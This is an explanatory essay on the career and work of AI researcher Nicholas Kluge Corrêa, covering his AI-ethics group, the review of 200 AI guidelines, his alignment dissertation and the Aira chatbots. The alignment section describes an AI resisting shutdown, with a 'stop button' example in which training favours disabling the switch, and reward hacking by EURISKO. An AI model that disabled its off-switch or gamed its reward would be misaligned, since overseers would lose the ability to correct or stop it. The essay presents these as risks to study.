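# Nicholas Kluge Corrêa: from AI ethics in Porto Alegre to AI research at Bonn

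## Who is Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, and how did he get from Porto Alegre to Bonn?

Nicholas Kluge Corrêa is a Brazilian researcher who works on machine learning and the philosophy of artificial intelligence at the University of Bonn, in Germany. He trained at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. He founded a group on AI ethics there in 2021 and led a review of 200 AI guidelines, in which governments, companies and other bodies set out principles for making and using AI. The journal *Patterns* published the review in 2023. At Bonn he builds language models, including the Tucano models for Portuguese, and releases them with their data and code.

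The fullest account of his career is his own *Curriculum vitae*, on his personal website. University catalogues, a Brazilian government agency and his employer in Bonn confirm much of what it lists from 2023 onwards. It is the only source for his first two degrees and his early research, though nothing in the other records conflicts with it.

### Some terms

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use AI, including whom a system may harm, who is responsible for the harm, and which uses a society should forbid. Corrêa described its underlying question as "What should AI do?" in Corrêa, Galvão and Santos's *Meet the authors* (2023), an interview in *Patterns*.

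A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its developers first split a large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a long or rare one may take three or four. In training, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over billions of tokens. To write, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

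After this training, a model is good at continuing a text but much less reliable at answering a question or following an instruction. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that changes how the model behaves. Developers may use requests with good replies, or pairs of replies with a judgement of which one is better. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of each kind, described in *Tucano 2 Cool*, their paper on the second generation of the Portuguese models.

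Alignment means getting an AI system to act on human goals and values without harmful side effects. Corrêa's doctoral dissertation, *Dynamic Normativity* (2024), described it as teaching human values to systems that are unlike humans, through training that is opaque and "gradient-based". The gradient is the calculation that determines which way to shift each parameter. The training is opaque because developers don't write the values into the model as rules and can't simply read them off the parameters afterwards. A developer who fine-tunes a model to be helpful, using the replies that users liked best, may end up with a model that flatters them, because users also approve of flattery.

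### From physiology to philosophy

Corrêa studied health sciences and engineering before turning to philosophy. From March 2010 to December 2014 he was a research assistant at PUCRS, where he was also studying for a bachelor's degree in health sciences. He assisted in studies of human physiology in weightlessness, including the biomechanics of exercise, and by his account co-authored several peer-reviewed publications from this work. He completed the bachelor's degree in 2014 and a master's in electrical engineering at the same university in 2017.

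In the *Patterns* interview, Corrêa said that he had been training machine learning models and studying how they work since his master's. So he could build such systems before he began writing a philosophy dissertation about what they ought to do. He also placed himself at the intersection of technical subjects and the humanities, and said that AI ethics was the part of it that interested him most.

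He then entered the doctoral programme in philosophy at PUCRS. His *Curriculum vitae* has no starting date for the doctorate, but the organisations he helped set up as a student roughly indicate the period. In March 2021 he co-founded AIRES at PUCRS, the Porto Alegre chapter of the AI Robotics Ethics Society, and was its president until April 2024. From June 2022 to May 2024 he was also a project lead at RAIES, the Brazilian network for ethical and safe AI that grew out of the chapter. The philosopher Nythamar de Oliveira, his doctoral supervisor, also co-founded the chapter and coordinated the network.

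### Research as "building things"

Corrêa gave his clearest description of how he works in the *Patterns* interview, published in October 2023, when he was close to the end of his doctorate. Asked what had made him a researcher, he credited his grandfather, a builder and artisan. He said he had developed a passion for construction early and carried it over to applications, websites, models and datasets. He saw research as a form of "building things", whether the result was a scholarly paper or a new repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

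He tied this to his view that data should be a "public good". Raw information is abundant, he argued, and the useful work lies in turning it into tools for other people. His example was the review of AI guidelines. He and his colleagues released all its code and data so that readers could reproduce or refute the findings, and so that nobody would have to read through the whole collection of documents again. He added that the paper might never have been written if a similar dataset and visual display had already existed, which suggests that he valued the dataset at least as much as the article.

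Corrêa's output fits this description fairly well, though friendly interviews of this sort show how a researcher would like to work. His dissertation came with a public code repository and a collection of models and datasets, and he and his colleagues released the training recipes, logs and source code of Tucano 2 along with the models.

### One dissertation, two doctorates

Corrêa lists two doctorates in philosophy, one from PUCRS and one from Bonn, both awarded *summa cum laude*, the highest grade, in 2024. They are based on the same dissertation, *Dynamic Normativity: Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Value Alignment*, which is about the conditions that any attempt to align an AI system has to meet.

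Both universities hold the thesis in their libraries. Bonn catalogues it as Kluge Corrêa (2024), *Dynamic Normativity*, and PUCRS as Corrêa (2024), so anyone searching for his work needs to try both forms of the surname. The two catalogues give the same English abstract and the same date, 13 May 2024, which Bonn lists as the day of acceptance. Bonn's entry also describes the doctorate as a *cotutelle*, an agreement under which two universities jointly supervise a doctoral candidate, who writes one thesis and receives a degree from each.

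De Oliveira supervised the thesis at PUCRS, and Michael Schulz co-supervised it at Bonn. A second PUCRS catalogue entry, for Corrêa's *Dynamic normativity* (2024), lists them as joint supervisors. Bonn lists both as referees, the examiners who assess a thesis. The grade therefore came from his supervisors rather than outside examiners, which is ordinary practice in German universities.

Bonn published the dissertation open access on 11 June 2024 through its Institute of Philosophy. The university classed it under both philosophy and computer science, and the catalogue entry links to Aira, the code and models that accompany the text. The dissertation covers both fields, beginning with metaphysics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and ending with language models that Corrêa aligned himself.

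Corrêa writes that study grants from "agencies like DAAD and CNPq" paid for all his graduate study, including his master's. DAAD is the German Academic Exchange Service, and CNPq is Brazil's national council for scientific and technological development. The PUCRS entry for his dissertation names a third agency, Capes, as sponsor. Capes is the Brazilian federal agency responsible for graduate education. The two accounts are compatible, since "agencies like" leaves room for other funders, and a doctorate across two countries could well have several. Neither account gives amounts or dates, so it is unclear which agency paid for which years.

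Capes also runs an annual prize for Brazilian doctoral theses. In the preliminary results, published on 18 August 2025, Corrêa's thesis received one of two honourable mentions in philosophy (CAPES, 2025). He lists the mention among his awards.

According to Unicamp's *Document lists 49 winners* (2025), a notice on the website of the State University of Campinas, the final results of 29 August named 49 winners, one for each field, from 1,543 entries. That is an average of about 31 entries per field, though philosophy may have had more or fewer. The mention is the only recorded judgement of the dissertation from outside the two universities that awarded the degrees. Because the dissertation competed against other philosophy theses, the mention is better evidence of its standing among Brazilian philosophers than of its technical merit.

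### The move to Bonn

Corrêa dates his arrival at Bonn to October 2023, when he became a research scholar there while still a doctoral student. The *Patterns* interview, published on 13 October, supports this, since Camila Galvão, a lawyer and then vice-president of AIRES at PUCRS, mentioned in it that he was now living in Germany. The *cotutelle* probably explains the stay, because such agreements normally require candidates to spend time at both universities. During the stay he developed language models and datasets for alignment, and prepared a series of open-access lectures on how to make machine learning systems ethical and safe.

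After he left Brazil, he stayed on from abroad as president of AIRES at PUCRS for about six months and as a project lead at RAIES for about seven. Galvão said that the two of them talked every day and that the time difference was their biggest problem. The team had already learned to work remotely during the pandemic, when it did most of the reading for the review of guidelines.

In February 2024 he became a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Science and Thought (CST), a centre at Bonn with ties to the university's Institute of Philosophy. The university accepted his dissertation three months later, and his *Curriculum vitae* shows the new post overlapping with his research scholarship until May. This is probably because he started the job before the formalities of his degree were over, as is common at the end of a doctorate.

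The Center for Science and Thought's staff page, *Nicholas Kluge Corrêa*, lists him in the philosophical part of "Certified AI", a project funded by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia that develops ways to test AI systems against agreed standards. It gives his specialisms as "Machine Learning Engineering and Philosophy of AI", and his areas of competence as alignment, AI ethics, AI safety and deep learning, the family of methods behind language models.

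His ties at Bonn have since spread from philosophy into computer science. One early sign was a workshop paper he co-wrote with Lucie Flek, the professor who leads Bonn's group for data science and language technologies, and others. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) sketches a way to keep very capable models under human guidance by having them divide hard tasks into parts that people can still check. Corrêa and the physicist Aniket Sen also started Polyglot, a Bonn project that builds language models for languages with few digital resources. He won first place in a competition for the most interesting results from the first year of Marvin, the university's computing cluster.

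By March 2026, Corrêa's affiliations had changed. The Tucano 2 paper lists three: the CAISA Lab at the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology, the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, and the CST. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a small language model for Hindi, appeared the same month and grew out of Shiza Fatimah's master's thesis. Corrêa, who had been a doctoral student himself two years earlier, supervised the thesis with Flek and Florian Mai. The paper's note on contributors describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the computing centre and the Lamarr Institute, and omits the CST.

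How he divided his time among the three is unclear. His *Curriculum vitae*, revised no earlier than August 2025, lists the CST as his only current employer, and the centre's staff page is undated. Most likely, he added a base in computer science to the one in philosophy, and his daily work shifted towards computer science. The latest dated evidence of his position comes from the March 2026 papers, so he could have changed posts between then and December 2026.

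## What did he do in Porto Alegre with AIRES and Nythamar de Oliveira?

During his doctorate, Corrêa worked mostly on the many ethical guidelines for AI that companies, governments and other bodies were publishing. He wanted to know whether these documents had any effect and whose interests they reflected. He did much of this work through a university group that he set up with his supervisor, Nythamar de Oliveira.

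### AIRES at PUCRS and the RAIES network

Aaron Hui founded the AI Robotics Ethics Society (AIRES) at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2018, to promote the ethical use and regulation of AI. Chapters followed at other American universities, including Stanford, Cornell and Caltech. The PUCRS chapter was the first outside the United States. It was based in the university's technology park, and Corrêa was its president for about three years.

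Accounts of who founded the chapter differ slightly. In the *Patterns* interview with Corrêa and colleagues, Corrêa is "its founder" in one answer, while a photo caption describes de Oliveira as "one of the founders". In his *Curriculum vitae*, Corrêa writes "I founded". Most likely, Corrêa had the idea and did the daily work, and de Oliveira, as a professor, gave the student's project its standing in the university.

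The RAIES network followed in 2022, coordinated by de Oliveira, who was Corrêa's doctoral supervisor. As a project lead, Corrêa worked on tools for assessing the impact of algorithms and building human values into software design, and he mentored students. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, the network started with a grant of about 3 million reais (roughly 500,000 euros) to AIRES and PUCRS, for a proposal he wrote during his doctorate. This is his account alone, and he doesn't name the funder. RAIES funded the group's best-known work, the review of 200 AI guidelines.

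### Can ethics govern AI?

De Oliveira works on ethics and political philosophy, including critical theory, a tradition that studies societies to expose and challenge their structures of power. Critical theory shaped the first paper on AI that he and Corrêa wrote together. Corrêa had started the paper alone and changed its subject while working on it.

An early draft, titled *The Automation of Acceleration: AI and the Future of Society*, broadly surveyed what AI might do to society and ended with a call for ethical standards that the whole world could accept. Corrêa (2020) narrowed the subject in a later draft, *Good AI for the Present of Humanity*, to two matters he thought AI ethics neglected: the harm the technology does to people and the lack of diversity among those directing it. He wrote at length about coltan, the ore of a metal found in almost every mobile phone, and about the Congolese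 miners who dig it without a fixed wage or labour rights.

*Good AI for the Present of Humanity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2021), the final version of the paper, mentions the Congo only in a passing question and has become an argument about government. It starts from the claim that ethical guidelines do little. Its main evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers work-related moral dilemmas. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had no detectable effect on the participants' decisions.

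The two authors then asked what the guidelines leave out. They drew on a review by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, in which only nine of 22 leading guidelines mentioned labour rights and unemployment caused by technology, and only two mentioned the industry's lack of diversity. They attributed these gaps to the fact that people in rich countries wrote most of the guidelines to reflect the values of their own societies. In Brazil, where Uber alone had more than a million drivers, self-driving cars raise the question of mass unemployment, which a guideline from California may not address.

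To remedy this, they proposed an international treaty with three main provisions. Many countries would sign it, including the leading technological powers. An international court could prosecute companies from those countries for crimes against humanity, a term the authors wanted to extend to the large-scale erosion of working conditions through technology. Companies would also need public approval before releasing an AI system.

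The diagnosis is stronger than the remedy, but McNamara's experiment tested one code on hypothetical dilemmas, so it can't show whether guidelines influence what a government buys or what a parliament later enacts. Corrêa and de Oliveira left the treaty's details to international negotiation and gave no reason why the United States or China would sign it. They raised two objections themselves, that a majority may vote for something discriminatory and that people don't have the time or attention to judge hundreds of technical decisions. They answered the second by saying that AI could help citizens take part in more decisions, which assumes that the systems in need of oversight can be trusted to help provide it.

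A second joint paper, with Diogo Massmann, was narrower and more practical. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares AI ethics with medical ethics, which has turned many of its principles into law. Following the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, the three authors explained why medicine succeeded. Doctors share the goal of protecting the patient's health, have a long ethical tradition, and can lose their licence or go to court if they break the rules. Software developers share no such goal, and in Brazil, as in many countries, they need no licence. Even if legislators turned the principles of AI ethics into professional rules, there would be no regulated profession to apply them to.

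The authors also cite a Finnish study of three health-technology start-ups, whose developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to act on them. One developer described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule. The paper concludes that ethics alone is not an efficient tool for governing AI, and that a first step would be to regulate developers as a profession and make ethics part of their training.

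A single country could do this without waiting for a treaty. But a licence binds the individual developer, and in a large company managers usually decide what to build and when to release it. Medicine has the same problem with drug companies, and governments deal with it by regulating the drugs as well as the doctors.

### From principles to tools

Corrêa also tried to make the principles usable by developers. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (Corrêa, 2021) is a practical guide for them, written in English and Portuguese for AIRES at PUCRS. It covers problems that existing systems already caused and leaves out the risks of more advanced future systems.

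The guide follows a machine learning system from start to finish, using the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will develop diabetes. The developer gathers patient records, trains the model on some of them and keeps the rest to test it. The model gives a probability, so the developer must also decide how high it has to be to count as a "yes". The system is then used on real people, who may differ from the patients in the records. Each step involves a human choice that can do harm, and Corrêa wanted companies to employ safety engineers and ethicists to oversee every step.

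His main example of harm was facial recognition by the Brazilian police. He cited a finding that 90.5% of the people arrested through it in 2019 were black, and 58 wrongful identifications recorded by public defenders in Rio de Janeiro, in which 70% of the accused were black. The Rio cases are weak evidence about AI, because Corrêa and de Oliveira described them in the treaty paper as false "photographic recognition", which in Brazilian police work usually means that a witness picks a suspect out of a set of photographs.

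In March 2023 Corrêa withdrew the guide from the preprint server, saying it had "incorrect and outdated information". He didn't say which parts were wrong. A copy is still available on PhilArchive, a repository for philosophy papers, but it is better read as a record of his thinking in 2021 than as current advice.

Corrêa and his colleagues later made a more systematic attempt, called ethical problem-solving. Developers fill in surveys about the likely impact of their system and receive recommendations based on the results. The team built a simple demonstration of an online service of this kind and released all the parts for others to adapt. The method gives developers something more definite to do than a list of principles does. Like the guidelines, however, it is voluntary, and the people answering the survey have an interest in a good result.

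### Reading 200 guidelines

The group's first and largest project was *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether the world's AI guidelines agreed with one another. Corrêa had the idea and invited Camila Galvão, the chapter's vice-president, to join him. The other authors were de Oliveira, Camila Barbosa, Carolina Del Pino, Luiza Galvão, Rodrigo Mambrini, Diogo Massmann, Edson Pontes Pinto, James William Santos and Edmund Terem. They came mainly from philosophy and law, with one group in psychology.

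The team began with two public inventories of guidelines, one of 167 documents from the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch and one of 90 from Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. After removing duplicates, they searched the web for more. They included almost any document that recommended or set rules for AI, such as codes of conduct, policy frameworks and practical tools, but left out academic papers. They used only documents available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, the languages they could read. The final sample had 200 documents from 37 countries.

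The team then read the documents by hand, in two phases. In the first, each member took a share and recorded where each document came from, what kind of institution produced it, which principles it contained and their wording. In the second, one member reviewed everyone's work to make the coding consistent, and the team settled doubtful cases together.

The readers started with 17 principles taken from earlier studies and finished with 17, though not all the same ones. They combined diversity, inclusion and accessibility into a single principle, dropped solidarity as a separate heading, and added children's rights, education, labour rights and truthfulness. They kept a principle only if it appeared more than ten times and could not be merged with another without changing its meaning.

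The five most common principles were transparency, reliability, justice, privacy and accountability, each grouped with related ideas such as safety or fairness. Reliability appeared in 78% of the documents. The team collected 137 descriptions of privacy, which would be about 69% of the sample if each came from a different document. Transparency was the most common principle in documents from governments (89.5%), reliability in those from companies (87.5%) and fairness in those from civil society groups (88.2%).

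Only nine of the documents, or 4.5%, proposed legally binding rules, and judging by the percentages, all nine came from governments. Even fewer, 2%, offered practical tools, which helps explain why the group put so much effort into making some.

Corrêa and colleagues reported that 2% of the documents dealt only with long-term dangers, such as AI systems more capable than people, though they put the figure at 1.5% elsewhere in the paper. They called the lack of attention to safety "alarming". But another 52% of the documents covered both short-term and long-term problems, and the paper's examples for that category range from job losses to existential risk, so the 2% figure doesn't show how many guidelines took long-term risks seriously.

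### How far the count can be trusted

For years the standard review of AI ethics guidelines was by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who covered 84 documents. They found 11 principles, led by transparency (in 86% of the guidelines), justice (81%), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (71%), responsibility (71%) and privacy (56%). Corrêa and colleagues reviewed more than twice as many documents and reached a similar list, with reliability as the main addition. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one team's choice of documents. The percentages are hard to compare because the two teams grouped the principles differently.

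The newer review is much easier to check. Besides releasing their data and code, Corrêa and colleagues built an interactive panel that lets readers filter the documents and see each one's wording of a principle. They called the earlier reviews irreproducible because none came with data in this form. That is a little harsh on Jobin and colleagues, who published a table of their documents and how they found each one, so another team could at least start from the same texts.

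Galvão said in the interview with Corrêa and colleagues that the hardest part of hand-coding was getting a large team to interpret texts in the same way. A company might write that it cared about its customers' data without ever using the word "privacy", and each reader had to recognise this as the same principle. Having one person review everything makes the results more consistent, but the whole dataset then reflects that person's judgement. The paper has no measure of how often two readers working separately would have agreed.

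This matters most for small differences. In the British documents, cooperation ranked sixth among the principles, appearing in 11 of 24 documents (45.8%), and diversity ranked seventh, appearing in 10 (41.6%). One changed classification would have tied them. The top five are much more reliable than the rankings below them.

The review acknowledges that guidelines sometimes used the same word for different ideas. In one document fairness meant that AI should create opportunities for everyone, and in another that it should not cause unjust harm. Most guidelines placed accountability on developers, but some extended it to users and even to algorithms. Under the second view, a company could blame a customer for a failure that the first view would make the company's responsibility, yet the review counts both kinds of document as supporting accountability. It is therefore good evidence that institutions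 around the world use a common vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on a law.

### The case for the Global South

The review's most striking result was that Western Europe (63 documents) and North America (69) produced about two-thirds of the sample. (The review gives the share as "a third", apparently by mistake.) Latin America produced seven documents, three of them from Brazil, and Africa produced one.

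The group saw this as confirming what it had been arguing since 2021. In an open letter that Galvão quoted in the interview with Corrêa and colleagues, AIRES at PUCRS wrote that almost the whole Global South was outside the debate on the principles that should govern AI. Galvão said this mattered in Brazil because people there "can't worry about data before worrying about hunger and unemployment". She thought guidelines from richer countries would not start from those concerns.

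Corrêa and de Oliveira had given a sharper example in their treaty paper. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, poorer countries with weaker data protection, before its work in the United States and Britain became a scandal. Despite the harm done in Nigeria and Kenya, the lawsuits that led to the company's closure came only after the American and British cases were known.

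Some of the imbalance may come from the method. Corrêa and colleagues admitted that their languages, their sources and their focus on guidelines could all have hidden documents from them. They found only 11 from China and one from India, two countries with a great deal of AI research. Language is an obvious explanation for China, but a weaker one for Africa, where English, French and Portuguese are official languages in many countries. The focus on guidelines probably matters more there. Corrêa and colleagues noted that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had laws on privacy and data protection, and that Mauritius had a national AI strategy. Those countries were dealing with some of the same problems through documents that the search missed.

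The evidence is best for Latin America. The team was Brazilian and could read Spanish and Portuguese, so neither language nor unfamiliarity with the region explains much of the gap. But the AlgorithmWatch inventory it started from listed no Latin American documents, as Corrêa had noted in his withdrawn guide, and the search terms given in the review are all in English. Even so, seven documents is very few for such a large region, and it seems unlikely that a better search would have brought Latin America level with Europe.

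This argument is in some tension with the group's earlier one. If guidelines have as little effect as Corrêa and de Oliveira claimed, a country loses little by not writing any. The best answer is in the review, where Corrêa and colleagues suggested that legislators might soon turn the principles into laws. A country that had no part in choosing the principles could then have to follow rules based on them, particularly if it buys its AI from abroad.

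Nearly two-thirds of the documents in the sample appeared between 2017 and 2019, before chatbots came into general use. Corrêa and his colleagues recognised that many already looked outdated because so few listed truthfulness as a principle. In an October 2023 interview with *Patterns*, Corrêa and Galvão said the group planned a larger "Worldwide AI Ethics 2.0" and a separate survey of the risks of recently published AI models. More languages and a wider range of documents would do more to show who is missing from the debate than a larger sample of the same kind.

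## What does he argue about alignment and the risks of AI?

Corrêa set out his views on alignment most fully in his dissertation, *Dynamic Normativity*, which he began in early 2021. In it, he argues that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, and that any attempt to prevent this through training has to meet certain conditions. He then tried the training methods on a series of small chatbots.

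### Why control is a problem

Corrêa starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could solve problems well across many domains. He makes no forecast of his own and claims only that AGI is a real possibility and raises questions worth considering now. He cites a survey of 170 experts, who on average gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. He also quotes famous scientists who wrongly dismissed a technology, such as Ernest Rutherford on nuclear energy. These quotations prove little, because one could list just as many inventions that experts promised but nobody delivered.

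He bases his account of the danger on two older ideas. Orthogonality means that you can't infer a system's goals from how good it is at reaching them. Instrumental convergence means that some steps, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on, help with almost any goal. A very capable system might therefore resist its operators without malice, because it can't reach its goal once they have switched it off.

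His "stop button" example shows how this could happen. A software agent moves through a grid and earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. The direct route crosses a switch that, half of the time, ends the run with no reward. A button off that route disables the switch. If the reward is worth 1, the direct route is worth 0.5 on average. If the detour to the button takes ten extra steps and each lowers the reward's value by 1%, the detour is worth 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90, so training for the highest reward favours disabling the switch. The direct route is worth more only if the detour lowers the reward's value by more than half.

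Corrêa accepts that a sceptic could dismiss the two ideas as speculation, so he also points to more familiar failures. EURISKO, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, invented rules of thumb and scored them on their usefulness. One rule earned one of the highest scores by being credited with other rules' successes. This is reward hacking, in which a system maximises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Another kind of failure is a side effect, such as a hiring model that favours one gender because its developers never specified that it shouldn't. These problems affect ordinary systems, so the case for working on alignment doesn't depend on AGI.

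The main alternative to alignment he considers is confinement, keeping a system in a closed environment where it can't do damage. He accepts it as a supplement but argues that, without alignment, it leaves people with a system locked in "an unusable box". If the field keeps its present methods, he sees only two options, ignoring the problem or solving it. Slowing down would be a third option, and the preface mentions the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on training systems stronger than GPT-4, but only as one sign of how much the field had changed. Corrêa doesn't take a side on the moratorium there.

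### AI and the climate crisis

Corrêa sounded less worried in public in 2023. He was optimistic about AI and understood why its pace alarmed some people, but he thought the climate crisis deserved more attention than chat models.

People who rank AI risk higher could answer Corrêa from his own dissertation, where he wrote that good security research targets worst-case scenarios and quoted a comparison with cities that construct earthquake-safe buildings even though an earthquake is unlikely. The greater danger would come from the successors to the chat models of 2023, and safety researchers would need methods ready before those systems arrived. Climate change also had treaties, ministries and a large scientific field behind it, so one more researcher might well have made a bigger difference in AI safety.

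This is a good argument for more work on AI safety, but it doesn't show that the climate gets too much attention. It also doesn't quite contradict Corrêa, who was comparing the climate with chat models, not with AGI.

The comparison has dated, however, and Corrêa's remarks are best read as a judgement on the chat models of 2023. The dissertation's list of AI achievements ends with a system that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has advanced considerably since. AI has also begun to speed up its own development, a possibility that Corrêa discussed with some reservations. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to cut the training time of the company's Gemini models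 by 1%.

### The conditions for alignment

Corrêa's necessary conditions are philosophical and concern whether alignment is permissible at all, while his sufficient conditions are a "blueprint" for aligning systems that learn from data. He presented both sets to a reading group at Bonn in April 2025. The group's account of the session, *Dynamic Normativity and Value Alignment* (2025), describes four philosophical assumptions and three technical guidelines.

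The first assumption is about what intelligence is. Corrêa defends it in a chapter where he discusses physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical, and asks whether artefacts can be intelligent. If intelligence needed something no machine could have, there would be no intelligent machines to align.

The other three assumptions are that intentions drive human behaviour, that intentions result from preferences about how things ought to be, and that those preferences leave traces others can observe. For example, when someone hands in a lost wallet, an observer can infer that the person meant to return it, and from this that the person thinks lost property ought to go back to its owner. A written account of the event could then become training data. If any of these assumptions is false, a system that learns from records of human behaviour isn't learning human values.

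According to *Dynamic Normativity and Value Alignment*, the mostly technical audience found these assumptions reasonable, but Corrêa warned that philosophers can find them very disagreeable. One reason to disagree is that people act from habit, addiction or lack of money, so a smoker who buys cigarettes may badly want to stop. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and denies that preferences are basic, either in human psychology or in ethics. On that view, a preference for harmless answers comes from a standard of harmlessness, and alignment should aim for that standard.

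The first technical guideline is to combine many people's preferences coherently and under uncertainty. This is hard because majority preferences can be circular. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no reply beats both of the others. Corrêa devotes a chapter to the problem and considers majority-based and consensus-based approaches.

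Developers must then make the combined preferences part of the system's objective, the quantity that training maximises, because a system can cause harmful side effects when its objective omits something people value. Corrêa gives the example of an agent that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path and nothing in the objective protects it. The last guideline is to add guardrails that limit unintended harm, since nobody can list in advance everything that needs protection.

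### Does the central claim hold?

Corrêa claims that any learning-based process that can't meet these conditions "will fail in producing aligned systems". In the usual sense of the words, this follows for the necessary conditions but not for the sufficient ones. Developers who ignored the technical guidelines might still align a system by some other route, so the claim holds only if the guidelines are necessary as well as sufficient.

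Corrêa uses the terms more loosely than a logician would. In the preface, he calls the practical chapters "a minimal set of strategies and methodologies". If "minimal" means that developers can't do without any of them, that closes the gap in the logic, but he then has to rule out every other way of aligning a learning system. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes one, training an assistant to meet the standards appropriate to its role instead of anyone's combined preferences. If that worked, it would produce an aligned system of a kind that Corrêa's claim rules out.

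The word "permissibility" causes a smaller problem. If the philosophical conditions determine whether alignment is morally permissible, then violating one would make alignment wrong but wouldn't necessarily make it fail. Corrêa's conclusion follows only if alignment is impossible without them.

The guidelines don't look sufficient either. *Dynamic Normativity and Value Alignment* points out that the companies behind today's chatbots already follow them. They train a reward model on human judgements, train the chatbot to score well on it, and filter the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but alignment remains unsolved. The group's explanation was that developers can learn only the preferences people have already expressed, while AI keeps creating situations in which people don't yet know what they want. Inner alignment is also a problem, because a model can score well on the right objective during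 training and still learn to pursue something else.

Corrêa could reply that the companies follow the guidelines badly, but he would then need to say how well they must follow them. The reading group suggested treating the two sets as philosophical conditions and practical guidelines, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. This reading is more defensible because it keeps most of the practical advice but drops the claim that anyone who ignores it is bound to fail.

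### The Aira chatbots

*Aira* (Corrêa, 2023) describes the chatbots that accompany the dissertation as an "experimentation playground for value alignment", intended only for academic research. For most of the English versions, Corrêa further trained variants of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. He also made a Portuguese version with 1.7 billion parameters, which the University of São Paulo (USP) includes in a list of Portuguese models. It was a forerunner of his work on Tucano.

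The smallest model, *Aira-2-124M-DPO*, was trained in two rounds. For the first, Corrêa collected requests and replies by prompting chatbots that other developers had tuned, including ChatGPT, and trained the model to imitate the replies. The second round used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The preference data came from a reward model, a separate network that scores how well a reply suits a request.

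In the online demonstration, the reward model also helps choose the answer. Suppose a user types "How can I make my girlfriend happy?", one of the sample questions on the model's page. Aira generates several candidate replies. One suggests planning a day around something she enjoys, one says only "buy flowers", and one includes a crude insult. The reward model might score them 1.8, 0.9 and 2.0, which puts the insulting reply first. A second network then scores each reply for toxicity, and the program removes the insulting one. The user sees the suggestion about the day out because it has the highest remaining score. If no reply had passed the safety threshold, the user would have seen a standard message.

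Corrêa tested the models on three benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen of statements about minority groups, some of them hateful. The table gives the percentage scores before and after the first round of training. The GPT-2 results come from the page for *Aira-2-124M-DPO*, and those for TinyLlama, a newer small model, from the page for *Aira-2-1B1*.

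| Starting model | Parameters | ARC | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 21.84 → 24.57 | 40.67 → 41.02 | 43.62 → 48.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 27.05 → 27.56 | 40.76 → 38.53 | 41.49 → 53.19 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 25.94 → 28.75 | 38.71 → 41.33 | 40.85 → 56.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 30.29 → 28.92 | 38.54 → 41.16 | 41.70 → 56.60 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 30.89 → 25.26 | 39.55 → 50.81 | 42.13 → 51.59 |

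Only the 124-million-parameter model has published scores for the second round. DPO raised its ToxiGen score to 54.79 and its TruthfulQA score to 42.61, and left its ARC score almost unchanged at 24.66.

The ToxiGen gains are weak evidence of better values. In the testing software Corrêa used, the model classifies each statement as hateful or not, so guessing would score about 50%. The best Aira model reached 56.70%. The test also measures whether a model can recognise hateful language, not whether it avoids such language in its own replies. On ARC, where most questions have four options, every model scored close to the 25% that guessing would give.

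The change was clearest in TinyLlama, whose TruthfulQA score rose by more than 11 points while its ARC score fell by more than five. Training a model to behave better in one respect can make it worse in another, and developers of much larger models also have to watch for this trade-off.

These models were small even when Corrêa trained them, and they can't show whether his methods would work on a system that plans ahead or deceives its users. The process needs little equipment or electricity, though. The second round for the smallest model used one graphics processor and 0.32 kilowatt-hours.

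Aira's training was far from the theory in the dissertation, which is about learning human preferences from the traces people leave. Aira learned to answer from the output of other companies' chatbots, and a reward model generated its preference data. Both sources derive indirectly from human judgements, but other developers collected many of those judgements for their own products.

### Keeping people in charge of more capable systems

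A month before the reading group met, Corrêa and three colleagues at Bonn, Florian Mai, David Kaczér and Lucie Flek, had proposed a way to address two problems together. The first is scalable oversight, since people can't reliably judge the answers of AI systems that work beyond human ability. The second is that human values change, so aligning a system once is not enough. One existing approach to oversight uses weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, but no human takes part after the first round, so the system's values can go out of date.

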